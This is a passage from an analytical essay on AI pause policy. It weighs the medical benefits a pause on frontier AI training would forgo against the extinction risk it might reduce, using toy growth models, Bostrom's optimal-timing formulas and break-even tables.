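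That guess isn't based on any experiment, and the shortage of biological data would probably hold such a model back. Millidge also concedes that in the long run, less capable general AI would slow progress everywhere. The pause he discusses is milder than a frontier training pause, so his optimism only partly applies to a halt on all general models more capable than today's.

### The case for a large loss

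Matthew Barnett expects general agents to matter far more for health than AlphaFold. In a comment under his post, he says the agents' usefulness and danger are "intrinsically linked". If he is right, Tegmark cannot ban the dangers of general AI without losing its benefits.

The link is real but weaker than Barnett suggests. AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices and also shortened Gemini's training, so the same ability served both science and the race to build stronger AI. But developers can limit what a capable system does without supervision. An agent that must ask a scientist before each experiment is slower than one that runs a laboratory by itself, but it keeps much of its value and is easier to stop.

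Barnett also argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly through wide use, and that a pause would interrupt the same process for AI. This is a better argument against banning existing models than against pausing frontier training. During a training pause, people would still use existing models and learn from their failures, though they would learn nothing about the faults of models that had not yet been built.

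Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the best-known optimist about cures, wrote in August 2026 that it will be "possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*. He had given the same range before, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* shows that he was then counting from the arrival of powerful AI. The newer forecast is bolder, unless he thinks such AI has already arrived or is about to.

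Amodei, who trained as a biologist, admits that the forecast sounds crazy to biologists. He also has a commercial interest in it, since Anthropic made similar claims about cancer and Alzheimer's disease in the prospectus for its stock market listing and sells its models to drug makers. A Morningstar analyst told CBS News that Anthropic has not yet worked out how to make this work lucrative. In a 15 August post, which Ma (2026) reported in Fortune, Amodei blamed the public's dislike of AI on a lack of trust. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the promise to cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring".

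The better evidence that a pause would forgo large benefits is how fast general models have improved. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that in four years these models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. If their benefits grow at a similar pace, their small share of past advances is weak evidence of what they will contribute in the next few years.

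### Why past shares do not settle it

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on growth. Suppose narrow systems yield 80 units of benefit a year and general models yield 20. Narrow benefits grow at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. During a three-year pause, the benefits of existing general models grow at the same rate, because more people use them. The total over T years is

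Total = B × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

Narrow systems start with a yearly benefit B of 80 units, which grows at a continuous rate g of 0.2 a year. Over three years they yield 80 × (e^0.6 − 1) / 0.2, or about 329 units, with or without a pause. General models yield about 82 units with a pause. The loss from the pause depends on how fast their benefits would have grown without it.

| Growth of general benefits without a pause | Narrow | General, no pause | General, paused | Share of total lost |
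|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 329 | 82 | 82 | 0% |
| Doubling every year | 329 | 202 | 82 | 23% |
| Quadrupling every year | 329 | 909 | 82 | 67% |

Narrow systems account for 80 percent of the benefit at the start in all three cases, so that share doesn't indicate whether a pause would forgo none of the total benefit or most of it.

The other assumptions matter too. These are the results of changing one at a time in the doubling case.

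| Change | Share of total lost |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Narrow benefits stop growing | 27% |
| Benefits of paused general models grow at 50% a year | 12% |
| Narrow and general systems start with 50 units each | 42% |

Benefits from narrow systems could well grow more slowly in future. AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and the mammography classifiers all learned from unusually large datasets with reliable answers. Scientists may have already used up many of the best datasets, and new ones are expensive to make. But even if benefits from narrow systems stopped growing, the share of future benefit that a pause would forgo would rise only from 23 to 27 percent.

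Aguirre's point about unused potential makes more difference. If people found new uses for existing general models fast enough that the models' benefits grew 50 percent a year, the loss would fall by about half. This seems possible at Penda's clinics, where staff often disregarded good advice from a model that is now old.

Millidge hopes for faster narrow science, but it would have to speed up greatly to make up the loss. Annual growth in narrow benefits would need to rise from 20 percent to about 38 percent in the doubling case and about 87 percent in the quadrupling case.

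The growth rate also depends on what the units measure. For new theorems, the quadrupling row is believable, because OpenAI's models went from doubtful attempts at ten research problems in February 2026 to hundreds of results, many with Lean proofs, by October. For patients' health, the 20 percent row is probably closer over the next three years. The best trial of a general model in clinics found no measurable benefit, and better models would still depend on slow experiments and busy staff.

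The losses could continue after the pause ends. In the doubling case, general models would yield 160 units a year after three years without a pause, but only 36 with one. If benefits then resumed doubling, they would stay about two years behind their level without a pause. Developers might instead catch up quickly, since chips and training methods could keep improving during the pause.

### The cost of delay

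If a treatment would save L lives a year once in use, and a pause delays it by T years, the cost is

Lives lost to delay = L × T

If a drug that would save 50,000 people a year arrives three years late, 150,000 people die whom it would have saved. The delay may be shorter than the planned pause if someone finds the drug with a narrow system, or longer if the pause runs past its planned end.

The largest possible value of L is the number of people who die each year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts it at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. At that rate, about 620 million people would die of all causes in ten years, so Barnett's figure is too high when he says that a decade's delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved. But the loss could be very large even if AI did much less than he hopes. If it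 prevented 1 death in 100, a three-year delay would lead to about 1.9 million more deaths.

Aguirre claims that almost everyone would still benefit after a wait. Ten years of deaths at the present rate equal about 8 percent of the people now alive, so his claim is fair for a short pause but much less so for a treaty lasting decades.

Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, objected that a shortage of ideas is not the main reason drugs take so long to develop. He pointed out that GLP-1 drugs, now widely used for weight loss, were in development for about half a century. Even if AGI arrived in 2030, he would expect it to have little effect before the early 2040s on the drugs people take.

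A delay in discovery still harms patients even when trials are slow. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to test. If researchers find it in 2028, patients get it in 2038, and if a pause delays the discovery until 2031, they get it in 2041. Patients still lose three years of benefit, but the loss comes long after the pause has ended. A government that reviewed the pause after three years would see no change in the number of new drugs and might wrongly conclude that the pause had done no harm.

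The loss would be smaller if drug companies already had more good candidates than they could test. Most new discoveries would then have to wait to be tested, and a pause would forgo only the difference in quality between the new candidates and those already waiting. A long testing period also gives other researchers time to find a substitute.

### Bostrom's model

In his paper, Bostrom weighs the deaths that would occur during a delay against the safety that a delay could add, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease.

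His simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

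(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. The result describes an average and is a poor guide to what risk anyone should accept. At a risk of 97 percent, people would almost certainly die immediately, but the 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years offsets this in the average. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

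The next version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula, rearranged, says to launch once the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and p is about 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk of failure by about 2 percentage points. But a person who waited would have about a 2 percent chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, so waiting longer gains nothing.

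These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety research can favour an earlier launch, because waiting then adds little safety. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, or value each extra year of life less than the one before. These usually lengthen the wait by months or a few years. With a 3 percent yearly discount on future life, for example, the 8.1-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years. The wait grows much more when the risk is high and research is slow.

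The short waits depend heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of 8.1 months under that assumption, but nearly 11 years if success would add only 20 years of life.

Medical progress during the wait would also reduce the harm of waiting. If people's death rate halved without superintelligence, the 8.1 months would become about six and a half years. Bostrom accepts the principle, and suggests it might make sense to wait 50 years if people could confidently expect a 90 percent fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. Narrow AI is one way it could happen, and the more it can do for medicine, the weaker his case for hurrying becomes.

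In a more detailed version, researchers learn much faster once they have an AGI system to test. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full use, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This reasoning mostly counts against an early pause in training, but people who think today's leading models are already close to AGI could use it to support a pause now.

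Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A short pause might become a permanent ban, or move the work to less careful countries. He also worries that if chips and methods improved during a pause, AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. Catching up quickly would reduce the forgone benefit, but it could also undo some of the safety gained during the pause.

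In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he is 65. In Bostrom's model, older people generally have more to gain from an early launch, but someone who thinks the launch will probably fail has little reason to want it early.

### Lives lost and risk avoided

Any estimate of forgone benefit covers only one side of the decision. Counting only people alive today and treating every death equally, a pause saves more lives than it costs if

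(cut in extinction risk) × 8 billion > L × T

Applied to a pause that delays AI's medical benefits by three years, this gives the following break-even points.

| Share of all deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to the delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 186 million | 2.3 percentage points |
| Half | 93 million | 1.2 points |
| One in 10 | 19 million | 0.23 points |
| One in 100 | 1.9 million | 0.023 points |

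Barnett's examples fit this rule. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He disagrees with supporters of a pause mainly about the size of the reduction, because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly lower it. If so, even a small forgone benefit would outweigh the reduction. By this rule, someone who thinks a three-year pause would cut the risk by five points should support it, even if AI would otherwise have ended all disease.

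Barnett also points out that most stories of AI causing human extinction require it to be capable enough to cure ageing. Conversely, people who expect AI to transform medicine within a decade are predicting very powerful systems, and they need a separate reason to think those systems will be safe. Anyone who doubts that AI will become so powerful should expect less danger, but also that a pause would forgo less benefit.

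The table leaves out economic gains, which would count against a pause, and dangers short of extinction, such as war and misuse, which would count in favour of one. It also counts the death of an 85-year-old the same as that of a child. If AI cures diseases but not ageing, the people it saves will gain fewer years on average than extinction would take from each person, so a smaller cut in risk would be enough to justify a pause. Including future generations would make the required cut much smaller still, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. Barnett rejects including them, partly because he thinks nobody can predict the effects of a delay so far ahead.
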